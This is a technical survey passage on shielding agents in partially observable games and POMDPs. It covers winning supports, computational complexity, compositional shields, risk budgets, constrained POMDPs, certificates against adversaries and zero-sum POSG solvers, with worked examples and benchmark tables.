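An agent may know how to stay safe in each of two states and still have no safe action if it can't tell them apart, so a set of states may not be winning even if each state in it is. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, prove that an agent can combine policies that win from different supports, since it always knows which support it has. They point out that the same is not true of states.

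### The distance game with a noisy sensor

Suppose the robot in the distance game has a sensor whose reading can be off by one cell. At distance 3, the sensor may read 2, 3 or 4, each with positive probability. The robot must still keep the distance between 1 and 4, so it has to end each of its turns at distance 2 or 3.

Say the robot knows that it starts at distance 2, and it keeps still. The vehicle moves unseen, so the distance is now 1, 2 or 3. All three can produce a reading of 2, and if the sensor gives that reading, the support remains {1, 2, 3}. No single move is then safe:

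| Robot's move | Possible distances afterwards | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Increase | 2, 3, 4 | From 4, the vehicle can break contact |
| Stay | 1, 2, 3 | From 1, the vehicle can hit the robot |
| Decrease | 0, 1, 2 | At 0, the robot has already hit the vehicle |

If the robot ends its first turn at distance 3 instead, a reading of 3 leaves the support {2, 3, 4}, which is just as bad. Those are the only two distances at which it could safely end its turn, so wherever it starts, it cannot be certain of staying safe. This holds even if it knows the starting distance exactly, since it can lose that knowledge within one round.

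One more cell is enough to restore certain safety. If the allowed distances are 1 to 5, the robot can follow a simple rule:

- If the reading is 2 or less, increase the distance.
- If the reading is 3, stay.
- If the reading is 4 or more, decrease the distance.

A reading of 2 or less means the true distance is between 1 and 3, so increasing it by 1 gives 2 to 4. A reading of 3 means the distance is already between 2 and 4. A reading of 4 or more means it is between 3 and 5, so decreasing it by 1 gives 2 to 4. The vehicle's next move can then only bring the distance to between 1 and 5, so the robot is safe for another round.

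This rule needs no memory, but a robot that tracks its support has more freedom. Suppose that it knows it ended its last turn at distance 2 and now reads 3. The distance cannot be 4, so the support is {2, 3}, and the robot may increase the distance as well as stay. The full permissive policy covers the 12 supports that can arise:

| Distances the robot can't rule out | Safe moves |
|---|---|
| {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | Increase |
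| {2}, {2, 3} | Stay, increase |
| {3} | All three |
| {2, 3, 4} | Stay |
| {4}, {3, 4} | Decrease, stay |
| {5}, {4, 5}, {3, 4, 5} | Decrease |

More generally, suppose the vehicle can change the distance by up to $v$ cells, the sensor can be off by up to $e$ cells, and the robot is at least as fast as the vehicle. The support can grow to $2e+1$ neighbouring distances, and the robot must end its turn with all of them at least $v$ cells inside both ends of the window. The smallest window that works therefore has $2(v+e)+1$ distances, so each extra cell of sensor error adds two distances to it.

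### How hard the problem is

The noisy distance game has few supports, but the number of supports can double with each state added. One of Junges and colleagues' test problems has 816 states and about $7.7\times10^{25}$ supports. That is far fewer than the roughly $10^{245}$ sets that could be formed from 816 states, because two states can share a support only if they can produce the same observation.

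Chatterjee and colleagues report that deciding whether the agent can be certain of staying safe is EXPTIME-complete. Building and solving the game on supports takes at most exponential time, and every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into this one. Every algorithm therefore needs exponential time in the worst case, whatever the adversary sees and even if there is no adversary. If the agent gets no observations and faces only chance, the problem is somewhat easier (PSPACE-complete), because the agent only has to find one sequence of actions.

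The proof that the problem is this hard uses an alternating Turing machine, an idealised computer with limited memory whose steps two opposing players choose. Roughly, chance secretly picks one memory cell to watch, and the agent must keep announcing what the machine reads. The agent loses if it makes a false announcement about the watched cell, and because it doesn't know which cell that is, it has to be truthful about all of them. The game needs only a few states per cell, but the support contains one possible state for each cell, so it describes the entire memory. With 40 cells that each hold 0 or 1, about 80 such states can represent $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, different memories.

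### Replacing the adversary with chance

Most software for hidden danger takes a POMDP, which has no adversary. For certain safety, this doesn't matter. The designer can let chance make the adversary's moves, as long as every action the adversary has gets some positive probability. With $m$ actions, for instance, each can have probability $1/m$:

$$P'(s'\mid t)=\frac1m\sum_{a'\in A_2}P(s'\mid t,a').$$

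This is positive exactly when some adversary action can lead from $t$ to $s'$. Therefore $V'$, the supports, the allowed actions and the winning region are all the same as before.

The designer needs only the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each state, and the readings that each state can produce. Nobody has to estimate probabilities, such as how often the sensor errs or how the other vehicle tends to drive. Carr and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on shielded learning, prove that the shield remains safe even if the graph contains transitions that never happen, though it may be stricter than necessary.

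Junges and colleagues' tool requires the state to determine the observation, so a noisy reading has to become part of the state. The game with distances 1 to 5 then has 15 states at the robot's turn, one for each possible pair of distance and reading.

The replacement can also extend results on existing benchmarks to deliberate adversaries. In the Evade benchmark, a robot has to reach an escape door without being caught by a faster robot. The model is a POMDP, so the pursuer moves by chance, but a shield that guarantees the robot is never caught works just as well against a pursuer that hunts deliberately, provided that the pursuer has only the moves in the model.

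Reaching the escape door is different from avoiding the bad states, because an adversary can prevent it in ways that chance cannot. As in most work on these shields, Junges and colleagues require a policy that avoids the bad states and also reaches a goal with probability one. In the corridor game, an adversary that stays near blocks the doorway forever, but one that tosses coins doesn't. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a small stochastic game with the same feature, in which the opponent keeps the agent from its target by always choosing the same action.

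In a POMDP, an agent that stays in the winning region and keeps trying every allowed action reaches the goal with probability one. This isn't enough against an adversary, because the adversary doesn't have to try every action. A designer who uses a POMDP tool for a game can therefore rely on its safety guarantee but not on its guarantee of reaching the goal. If only safety matters, the designer should also leave the goal out of the computation, since a shield built for both will keep the agent out of safe places from which it can't be sure of reaching the goal.

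Solving the game on supports doesn't settle the question of the goal either. Both players see everything in that game, so the agent gains nothing by randomising, but in the original game it may need to randomise to get past an adversary, as in the two-door example. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a larger construction that handles one-sided games in exponential time. When both players have limited views, and the agent may randomise and sees the outcomes of its random choices, the problem becomes 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst cases take doubly exponential time.

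### Finding the winning supports

Building the game on supports and solving it directly is slow in practice too. Junges and colleagues tried this on 12 test problems with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, and only three runs finished. Their own method finished all 12. It looks for simple winning policies and joins them together, without ever building the whole game.

The program first searches for a policy that chooses its action from the current observation alone. It writes the requirements as logical constraints, such as "if the policy can reach this state and takes this action here, it can also reach these next states", and gives them to a solver. To ensure progress, it also assigns each state a rank and requires some next state to have a lower rank. Once the solver finds a policy, all the states that the policy can reach and that share an observation form a winning support.

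The next search can use the earlier policies as shortcuts. In one example, three short corridors lead off a passage in a maze. The middle corridor ends at the goal and the outer two end in traps, but all three look the same from inside. An agent that may be in either outer corridor must go back to the passage, but in the middle corridor it must go forwards, so no fixed response to what it observes in the corridors works. The solver first finds a policy that works from the ends of the passage. It can then solve the case where the agent may be in either outer corridor with "go back, then follow the policy already found".

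A subset of a winning support is also winning, since an agent that knows more can do at least as well. The program therefore needs to store only the largest winning supports. For the 1-to-5 distance game, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} represent all 12.

The search can stop at any time with a region that is safe to use. It may miss some winning supports, although Junges and colleagues report that on their benchmarks the final region matched the largest one, presumably where the direct method had finished and they could compare. The larger version of each of their six problems gave these results:

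| Problem | What the agent must avoid | States | Supports | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Collecting a dangerous rock | 816 | $7.7\times10^{25}$ | 753 |
| Refuel | An obstacle and an empty battery | 302 | $7.4\times10^{19}$ | 3 |
| Evade | Capture by a faster robot | 8,108 | $4.4\times10^{11}$ | 613 |
| Avoid | Patrolling robots | 13,021 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 745 |
| Intercept | Letting another robot leave the grid | 4,705 | $2.7\times10^{9}$ | 86 |
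| Obstacle | Fixed traps | 65 | $2.9\times10^{17}$ | 30 |

The number of states is a poor guide to how long a shield takes to compute. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, the 2025 paper by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, includes timings for larger versions of the same problems. A whole-model shield took 1,510 seconds for Evade with 10,368 states, but 6,314 seconds for Obstacle with only 257. With 401 states, Obstacle did not finish within $10^5$ seconds (almost 28 hours). The robot in Obstacle sees only whether it is on a trap or at the exit, so nearly all of its positions look alike and almost any set of them can be a support.

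### Splitting the model into regions

Two groups have tried to avoid this growth by cutting the map into parts and computing a shield for each. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) starts with the room that contains the goal and finds its winning region. The doorways into that region then become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the program works outwards until nothing changes.

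The room-by-room shield allows the agent less freedom than the whole-model shield. In one example, the only safe route from a robot's cell goes back into the previous room and re-enters the current one further along, which is possible because the robot's moves sometimes carry it two cells. The whole-model shield includes the cell, but the room-by-room shield excludes it because neither room contains a safe route by itself.

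The room-by-room shield can handle larger problems than the whole-model shield. With an hour to compute each region, Sheng and colleagues' whole-model shield failed on a rock-collecting problem with 37,000 states, while the room-by-room version handled one with 1.2 million.

The 2025 method by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu splits Obstacle and Refuel into quadrants. It splits Evade and Intercept into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. The agent may take an action only if every part's shield allows it. The method took 1,609 seconds on Evade with 16,391 states, which the whole-model method could not finish.

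The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environments, but the sizes it reports show an increase of less than five times. The largest model shielded as a whole had 10,368 states, and the largest model of stated size shielded in parts had 49,235. Shielding in parts also worked for Evade on a 16-by-16 grid, but the paper doesn't give that model's total size, which would have to be about a million states to justify the claim. The paper doesn't compare its results with those of Sheng and colleagues, who had already reached 1.2 million states on a different problem.

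A more serious limitation of their theorem is that it proves the combined shield never lets the agent enter a bad state, but not that the agent always has an allowed action. In the noisy distance game, for example, we can split the 1-to-4 window into a near half, with distances 1 and 2, and a far half, with 3 and 4. Each half treats a state as frozen once it leaves that half, so each has a shield that appears to work forever. The near shield can always allow "increase", and the far shield can always allow "decrease".

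If the robot starts at distance 2 and stays there, which the near shield allows, a reading of 2 then gives the support {1, 2, 3}. The near shield allows only "increase" for {1, 2}, and the far shield allows only "decrease" or "stay" for {3}, so the robot has no move left even though it has broken no rule. The same method works with a 1-to-5 window and a cut between 3 and 4, because there is always at least one move that both shields allow.

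Sheng and colleagues' proof appears to have a similar gap. It follows the agent's support through one room until all of it has reached the next, freezing the states that get there first. A real robot that might already be in the next room cannot pause until every state in its support has arrived. A designer can check for this problem by tracking supports across the boundaries and confirming that each one leaves at least one common action, but this brings back some of the work that the split was meant to save.

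### What the shields prevent and what they cost

Carr and colleagues' 2022 paper tests pre-shields on agents that learn by trial and error in the six problems above. For REINFORCE, one of the five learning algorithms tested, the number of episodes that ended in a bad state, averaged over the six problems, was:

| Setting | During 5,000 learning episodes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
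| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the last two settings the agent began with a shield and then lost it. Fading the shield out teaches the agent to imitate most of what the shield did, but the agent still fails occasionally, so safety is guaranteed only while the shield is in place.

Telling the agent which states it might be in (its support) does not replace the shield. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent had learned to estimate the value of each move. It rated going south at 784 and west at 733, averaged over the cells in its support. It went south, but it was in a cell where that move led to a trap, and it lost 1,000 points. A shield would have blocked the move because of that one cell, however high the move's average value.

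Shields often increased the reward as well. In Obstacle, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survived and reached the exit after about 47. In Evade, a random agent reached the door in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one. Staying alive longer gives an agent more chances to find a rare reward.

Refuel shows the opposite effect. An unshielded rover can often reach its goal in under 13 steps if it risks running out of fuel. A shielded rover turns back to recharge, so it may not reach the goal in a very short episode. This disadvantage shrinks as episodes get longer, because the rover can keep trying until its uncertain movements carry it far enough on one charge.

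Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu also report no violations with their combined shields. During learning, 75% of runs succeeded with the combined shields and 90% with a whole-model shield. After learning, both reached 95%. Their figures for unshielded agents are exactly the 3,153 and 1,023 above, even though they average over four problems instead of six. They probably reused the earlier numbers, so their comparison with unshielded agents isn't independent evidence.

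Sheng and colleagues put the shield inside a planner that simulates possible futures before each move. They tried checking only the next move, and also checking every move in the simulations. These are the average returns over ten runs with the room-by-room shield:

| Problem | States | No shield | Unsafe visits without a shield | Check next move only | Check every simulated move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
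| Obstacle | 82 | 974 | 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel | 1,081 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample | 37,000 | 1,013 | 0.5 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample | 1.2 million | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

Neither shielded version visited an unsafe state. Checking only the next move can greatly reduce the reward the agent earns, because the planner then pursues rewards through later actions that the shield will block. The two-stage method can fail in the same way. Checking every move avoids most of this loss, although on the largest problem the agent earned about half as much as it did without a shield.

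The zeros in these runs are weaker evidence than a proof, because the shield checks only the 10,000 sampled states, called particles, that the planner uses to represent the agent's belief. If the particles were independent draws, a state with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from the sample about 37% of the time, and an action that is dangerous only in that state could pass the check. The planner can close this gap by also using the transition graph to track the belief's exact support, meaning every state with nonzero probability, and giving that set to the shield.

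## When some risk must be accepted

The robot with the noisy range finder has no certainly safe policy when it must stay between 1 and 4 cells from the other vehicle. The designer can sometimes change the problem, for instance by allowing a fifth cell or buying a better sensor. Otherwise the robot must either stay at home or run a risk. If it runs a risk, the designer has to set a risk budget, the largest acceptable probability of entering the avoid set.

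A risk budget usually needs a horizon, the number of steps it covers. Suppose the agent cannot guarantee its safety from any state, even when it has just learned which state it is in. By the proof about blind adversaries, there are then numbers $N$ and $c>0$ such that, from any point in the game, an adversary choosing at random makes the agent fail within $N$ rounds with probability at least $c$. The agent survives $k$ stretches of $N$ rounds with probability at most $(1-c)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Over an unlimited horizon it therefore fails with probability one and cannot meet any budget below 100%. In the hiding game, for example, an agent facing the blind adversary is still free after 20 rounds with probability 0.12, but after 100 rounds with probability 0.00003. An unlimited horizon makes sense only if the agent has some chance of reaching lasting safety, like a robot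 that crosses a dangerous street and then parks.

### What no algorithm can decide

When some risk must be accepted, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy keeps the risk within a given budget. Chatterjee and colleagues derive this from work on probabilistic automata, which are POMDPs where the agent observes nothing, so a policy is a sequence of actions. The question is therefore undecidable even with no adversary and no observations. If both players see the state, the question is decidable and lies in NP ∩ coNP. The agent then has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

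The difficulty is that a probability can store arbitrarily many digits. Let a hidden variable be 0 or 1, and let $x$ be the probability that it is 1. One action can turn $x$ into $x/2$ and another can turn it into $x/2+1/2$. In binary, the first inserts a 0 directly after the point, the second inserts a 1, and both shift the other digits one place to the right. A sequence of actions therefore writes a sequence of digits into $x$. Each action can also write digits into a second probability $y$.

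Now suppose that the agent must stop at some point, and that chance then applies one of three tests. Using independent copies of the hidden variables, the agent fails with probability $x^2$ in a quarter of cases, $y^2$ in another quarter and $1-xy$ in the remaining half. The total risk is

$$\tfrac14x^2+\tfrac14y^2+\tfrac12(1-xy)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14(x-y)^2.$$

The agent can meet a budget of one half exactly when some sequence of actions makes $x$ and $y$ equal. With a suitable encoding, this is Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether copies of given dominoes, with digits on both halves, can be laid in a row so that the top and bottom read the same. No algorithm solves it in general. An agent that may go on forever could avoid these tests by never stopping, but Chatterjee and colleagues report that the threshold question is undecidable for plain safety too.

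Over $T$ steps there are only finitely many histories, so an algorithm can find the lowest possible risk $r_T$. This risk never decreases as $T$ grows, and without an adversary it converges to the lowest risk over the unlimited horizon. In that case, if a risk budget is too small, $r_T$ will exceed it at some finite $T$. Computing $r_T$ cannot prove that a budget is large enough. For that, the designer needs a policy whose risk can be computed and is within the budget, such as a finite-memory policy. Failing to find one with ten memory values does not rule out finding one with eleven.

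### Reward under a budget

A constrained POMDP adds a cost $C$ and a budget $\beta$ to an ordinary POMDP:

$$\max_\sigma\;E^\sigma\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E^\sigma\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\beta.$$

Let $C(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads directly from $s$ into the avoid set, and suppose that play ends on entering the set and that the cost is undiscounted. Then the expected total cost is the probability of ever entering the avoid set, and the constraint is the threshold claim with $p=\beta$.

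The model has no adversary. When safety must be certain, a designer could model the adversary's moves as random, but a risk budget depends on how probable each move is. A policy that meets a 1% risk budget against a vehicle moving at random may fail far more often against one that pursues the agent.

If the agent could have only finitely many beliefs, a linear programme would solve the problem exactly. Its variable $y(b,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ at belief $b$:

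$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad&\sum_{b,a}y(b,a)R(b,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad&\sum_ay(b',a)=[b'=b_0]+\gamma\sum_{b,a}\Pr(b'\mid b,a)\,y(b,a)&&\text{for every }b',\\
&\sum_{b,a}y(b,a)C(b,a)\le\beta,\qquad y\ge0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket is 1 for the starting belief $b_0$ and 0 otherwise. The first constraint requires the agent to leave each belief as often as it arrives there, and the second enforces the budget. At belief $b$, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to $y(b,a)$. Since most POMDPs have infinitely many beliefs, planners work with a finite sample of them. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) does this and produces a finite-memory policy.

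Another approach penalises cost with a weight $\lambda$. The planner solves an ordinary POMDP with reward $R-\lambda C$, then raises $\lambda$ if the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it if the policy is below the limit. Suppose a fast route earns 10 points with an 8% risk, a slow route earns 6 with no risk, and the limit is 2%. The fast route is worth $10-0.08\lambda$, so the planner chooses it whenever $\lambda$ is below 50 and exceeds the limit. When $\lambda$ is above 50, the planner chooses the slow route and takes none of the allowed risk. The best policy takes the fast route one time in four, which earns 7 points at exactly 2% risk. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) proved in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that optimal policies under a cost limit may have to randomise, even with no adversary to confuse.

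Large problems call for planning during the run. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) builds a tree of simulated futures from the current belief, averages reward and cost separately, and adjusts the weight it puts on cost as the simulations accumulate. It needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. But it estimates cost from finitely many simulations, and a few hundred can easily miss a one-in-a-thousand failure.

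### How a plan can meet its budget and still be dangerous

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each delivery. On 90% of mornings the air is calm and the flight is safe. On the other 10% there is a storm, in which the drone can still deliver the parcel but will certainly crash on the way home. If the limit on crash risk is 10%, the best plan is to fly every morning, even in a storm, when the drone's own model predicts a certain crash. This plan has a risk of exactly 10% and earns 10 points on average, against 9 for staying home in storms.

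The plan stays within its budget because the risk is averaged over the safe mornings as well as the fatal one. If the drone planned afresh in the storm with the same 10% budget, it would fly only one time in ten, so the morning plan would differ from the one made the evening before. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2024) analyse this inconsistency in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They require the expected future cost to stay within the budget after every history, and they prove that the best policy then doesn't have to randomise. Under their rule, the drone stays home in storms.

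The recursive rule can also be too strict. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 meets a gust that leaves the drone with a 50% chance of crashing whatever it does. The overall risk is 0.05%, but after the gust the future risk is 50%, so a recursive budget of 10% forbids the flight. A designer who adopts the rule has to decide what to do about histories in which bad luck has pushed the future risk above the budget.

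Discounting gives late failures little weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, a failure at step 50 counts as $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08 of a failure, so a discounted budget of 1% permits a 13% chance of failing at step 50. From step 90 onwards it permits certain failure, because $0.95^{90}$ is just under 0.01. Planners discount rewards partly for mathematical convenience, and a designer who applies the same factor to the failure cost loses the safety claim without any warning from the solver.

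A chance constraint avoids this by limiting the probability itself:

$$\Pr{}^\sigma(\text{enter }B\text{ within }T\text{ steps})\le p.$$

When the cost measures damage, an expected loss of one point could mean a certain scratch worth one point or a 1% chance of losing something worth 100. A chance constraint on the larger loss distinguishes these cases. It doesn't stop the drone from flying into the storm, because the probability of a crash over all mornings is still 10%.

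For a fixed risk budget, a longer mission allows less risk per step. A 1% budget spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows about 0.001% per step, or one failure in 100,000. If a designer misreads the budget as 1% per step, an agent that uses all of it survives the whole mission with probability $0.99^{1000}$, about 0.00004. An even split also wastes budget on safe steps. If only ten of the 1,000 steps are dangerous, each of those ten can have 0.1%.

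### Why there is no largest permissive policy

When safety must be certain, a single permissive policy contains every safe one. This no longer holds under a risk budget. Suppose a robot comes to two crossings in turn, each with a shortcut that carries a 5% risk, and its budget is 5%. A policy that allows only the first shortcut or only the second is within budget. A policy that allows both lets the robot take both, for a risk of $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. The two smaller policies are therefore each as large as the budget permits, and neither contains the other.

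With memory, the permissive policy can track the remaining risk budget and allow the second shortcut only if the robot has not taken the first. But suppose the robot passes a light that is green or red with equal probability, then reaches a shortcut with a 10% risk. Allowing the shortcut after only one of the colours gives an overall risk of 5%, which is exactly the budget. Allowing it after both gives 10%. The robot sees only one colour per trip, so a record of the risk it has already taken can't determine when to allow the shortcut. A recursive budget of 5% resolves this by blocking the shortcut after either colour.

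Someone therefore has to divide the budget. The integer programme that Dräger and colleagues use divides it through the penalties for removing actions, and if the penalties are equal, the solver may favour either colour. A shield with a risk budget reflects its designer's choice, and another equally valid shield might have let the agent earn more reward.

### Certifying a fixed policy

None of this covers a deliberate adversary. Finding the best policy against one is hard, but checking a given policy is much easier. Suppose a fixed policy $\sigma$ has a finite set $M$ of memory values, and $\mu(m,z,a)$ is the next value after memory $m$, observation $z$ and action $a$. An adversary that sees the state and knows the agent's memory value then faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are pairs $(s,m)$. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2020) use the same fact in a convergence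 proof in *Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications*.

Its highest chance of forcing a failure is the smallest non-negative solution $u$ of the following inequalities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u(s,m)&\ge1&&s\in B,\\
u(s,m)&\ge\sum_zO_1(z\mid s)\sum_a\sigma(a\mid m,z)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u\big(s',\mu(m,z,a)\big)&&s\in S_1,\\
u(s,m)&\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s',m)&&s\in S_2,\ a\in A_2.
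\end{aligned}
$$

A linear programme that minimises the sum of the $u(s,m)$ finds this solution. The charging robot has 672 states, not counting the turn, so a policy with ten memory values would give 6,720 unknowns for each player's turn, a small problem by current standards. Any other non-negative solution is also a valid upper bound on the risk. A sceptic can therefore check a claimed bound by substituting the numbers, without trusting the solver or knowing how the designer found the policy. If the budget covers $T$ steps, a step counter becomes part of the state.

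The bound also holds for any adversary that has the same moves and sees less.

In the noisy distance game with distances 1 to 4, suppose the sensor is right 80% of the time, reads one cell too low 10% of the time, and reads one cell too high 10% of the time. A sensible robot increases the distance at readings up to 1 and decreases it at readings of 4 or more. It is unclear what the robot should do at readings of 2 and 3. The next table gives the risk against a vehicle that sees the distance. A round is the vehicle's move followed by the robot's reply.

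| Rule at readings 2 and 3 | Distances where the rule can fail | Worst risk per round | Over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase at 2, decrease at 3 | 2 and 3 | 10% | 88% |
| Stay | 1 and 4 | 10% | 88% |
| Toss a coin between those two rules | All four | 5% | 64% |

Under the rule in the top row, a robot at distance 2 misreads the distance as 3 one time in ten and moves in to distance 1, where the vehicle hits it. If the robot always stays instead, the vehicle closes in to distance 1, and one time in ten the robot reads 2 and doesn't move away. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss halves the risk because the vehicle cannot predict which mistake the robot will make.

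No policy, even one with unlimited memory, can keep the risk below 5% a round against this vehicle. At distance 2, the vehicle can toss a coin to choose between moving to 1 and moving to 3. Whichever it chooses, the sensor reads 2 one time in ten, and every action available to the robot is fatal at one of the two distances. The same problem arises at distance 3, where the vehicle can move to 2 or 4. The certificate for the coin-tossing robot is therefore exact. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 rounds, the sensor could err in each direction only about twice in 100,000 readings.

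The certificate is somewhat pessimistic if fog prevents the vehicle from seeing the distance. If the vehicle then tosses a coin between closing in and backing off, it exploits only half of the robot's mistakes, and the risk is 2.5% a round, or 40% over 20 rounds. A better strategy for the blind vehicle might raise that risk, so the worst case over 20 rounds is between 40% and 64%.

### When hiding is the defence

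The gap is widest in games won by hiding. In the hiding game, a searcher that sees the state always succeeds, so the certificate assigns a risk of 100% to every policy and gives no reason to prefer random hiding to staying in one room forever.

To get a useful number for the risk, the designer has to model what the adversary sees. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces a POMDP over the same pairs $(s,m)$, in which it observes only $z_2$. The agent's true risk is the adversary's highest probability of success in this POMDP. An exact algorithm can compute this risk over a short horizon, but over longer horizons the designer needs an upper bound on the value of the POMDP.

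Giving the adversary extra information always produces such a bound, and the right information makes the adversary's problem easy to solve. Suppose the searcher in the hiding game learns, after each search, where the agent was. Past rooms don't help it, so it still catches the agent with probability 0.1 a round, and the bound over 20 rounds is 0.88, which equals the true risk. If the searcher instead learns the agent's room before the search, the bound is 100% again. The extra information should therefore simplify the adversary's problem without revealing the secret that protects the agent.

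Simulated attacks give lower bounds on risk. If a trained attacker defeats a policy in 3% of a large number of trials, the risk is at least about 3%. A stronger attacker could do better, so repeated failures to break a policy don't guarantee that it is safe.

### Computing the policies of both players

Ramasubramanian and colleagues look for a good defender policy when both players have noisy observations of the game. Both use finite-state controllers, which are randomised policies with finite memory. Combining the game, the two controllers and a small automaton that tracks the mission's progress gives a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left for either player. The mission's chance of success is the probability that this chain ends up in an acceptable set of states and stays there.

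Their method first deletes defender moves that some adversary move could turn into a violation. It then improves the remaining controllers with repeated max-min updates, in which the defender maximises the success probability while the adversary minimises it. If improvement stalls, the method adds memory to the defender wherever looking one step ahead indicates a possible gain.

In their test, a robot on a 5 by 4 grid must keep returning to a target and never hit an obstacle. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, or 0.6 when the adversary attacks. The table gives average success rates over 100 trials. The last two columns are for a defender that planned as if there were no adversary.

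| Defender's memory values | Against an adversary with one memory value | Against an adversary with two | No-adversary plan, not attacked | No-adversary plan, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

Planning for the adversary raises the success rate under attack by 18 to 20 percentage points. Giving the defender more memory adds at most four points, which is within the standard deviation of the trials, while giving the adversary a second memory value lowers the rate by eight to ten. This is a problem for the guarantee, because the method assumes that the defender knows the size of the adversary's controller. The success rates are not guaranteed against an adversary with three memory values.

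As printed, the updates choose the defender's behaviour separately for each true state, and the method then solves linear equations to convert this into behaviour based on observations. On a grid with 20 squares and two possible observations, there are ten times as many equations as unknowns, so a solution need not exist. Unless the implementation restricts the choices in advance, some of the reported success rates may be for a defender that has more information than its sensor provides. Running the certification step on the final controller would settle this.

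In *Partially Observable Games for Secure Autonomy*, Ahmadi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2020) pose the same max-min problem for a team of robots under cyberattack. Two robots scout for a third, and the attacker can disable either scout for a step. Their formulation multiplies unknown action probabilities by unknown costs, so the problem is non-linear and may have many local optima. They propose heuristics for solving it but report no computed policies.

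### Solvers for zero-sum games

A finite-horizon safety problem in which both players see only part of the state is a zero-sum POSG in which the agent loses one point to the adversary if play enters the avoid set. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) solves such games from the viewpoint of a planner who tracks the occupancy state, which is the joint probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' private histories. Neither player sees the occupancy state, but the planner can compute it from the two policies. In the planner's version of the game, each player chooses a decision rule, which assigns action probabilities to all of that player's private histories at once.

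They prove that the translation preserves the game's value and equilibria, and that each player can carry out the resulting policy using only its own observations. Their algorithm samples occupancy states, builds an approximate value function from them, and finds good decision rules by linear programming. It measures a policy by its exploitability, which is how far a best-responding opponent can push the result below the value of the game.

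Their theorem bounds this error. Let $\ell$ be the horizon, $m$ the largest possible reward or loss in one step, and $\delta$ the greatest distance from any reachable distribution (of the hidden state and the agent's history, given the opponent's) to the nearest sample. Then

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{4m\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[1+(\ell+1)\gamma^{\ell+2}-(\ell+2)\gamma^{\ell+1}\Big].$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches $2m\delta(\ell+1)(\ell+2)$. With $\ell=10$ and $m=1$ this is $264\,\delta$, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a sample within about 0.00004 of every reachable distribution. In practice the authors rely on measured exploitability. They also discard redundant samples and functions to save time, but warn that discarding both can void the formal guarantee.

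Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, make each update cheaper. The planner fixes one player's decision rule first and then works out the other player's reply, which replaces one large linear programme with smaller ones. The players in the real game still move simultaneously. These are some of the results, with the time in seconds and the exploitability in the units of each game's reward:

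| Game | Steps | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 5 | 51 s, error 0.00 | 30 s, error 0.00 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 7,648 s, error 0.05 | 287 s, error 0.02 |
| Adversarial tiger | 14 | Timed out | 1,840 s, error 0.18 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 23,798 s, error 0.05 | 1,616 s, error 0.00 |
| Broadcast channel | 10 | Timed out | 1,377 s, error 0.05 |
| Competitive tiger | 7 | 1,685 s, error 0.06 | 450 s, error 0.08 |
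| Competitive tiger | 10 | Timed out | 847 s, error 0.03 |

An older heuristic search method timed out on all of these, and a standard algorithm for games such as poker ran out of memory on all but the shortest. The 2026 paper's method has a larger error than its predecessor on competitive tiger at four, five and seven steps, although the paper claims it is always at least as accurate.

The games have few states. In the tiger games, the hidden state is which of two doors has a tiger behind it, and the recycling and broadcast games have four states each. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. A player with three actions and two observations has six possible action-observation pairs per step, so it has over ten million possible histories by its tenth move.

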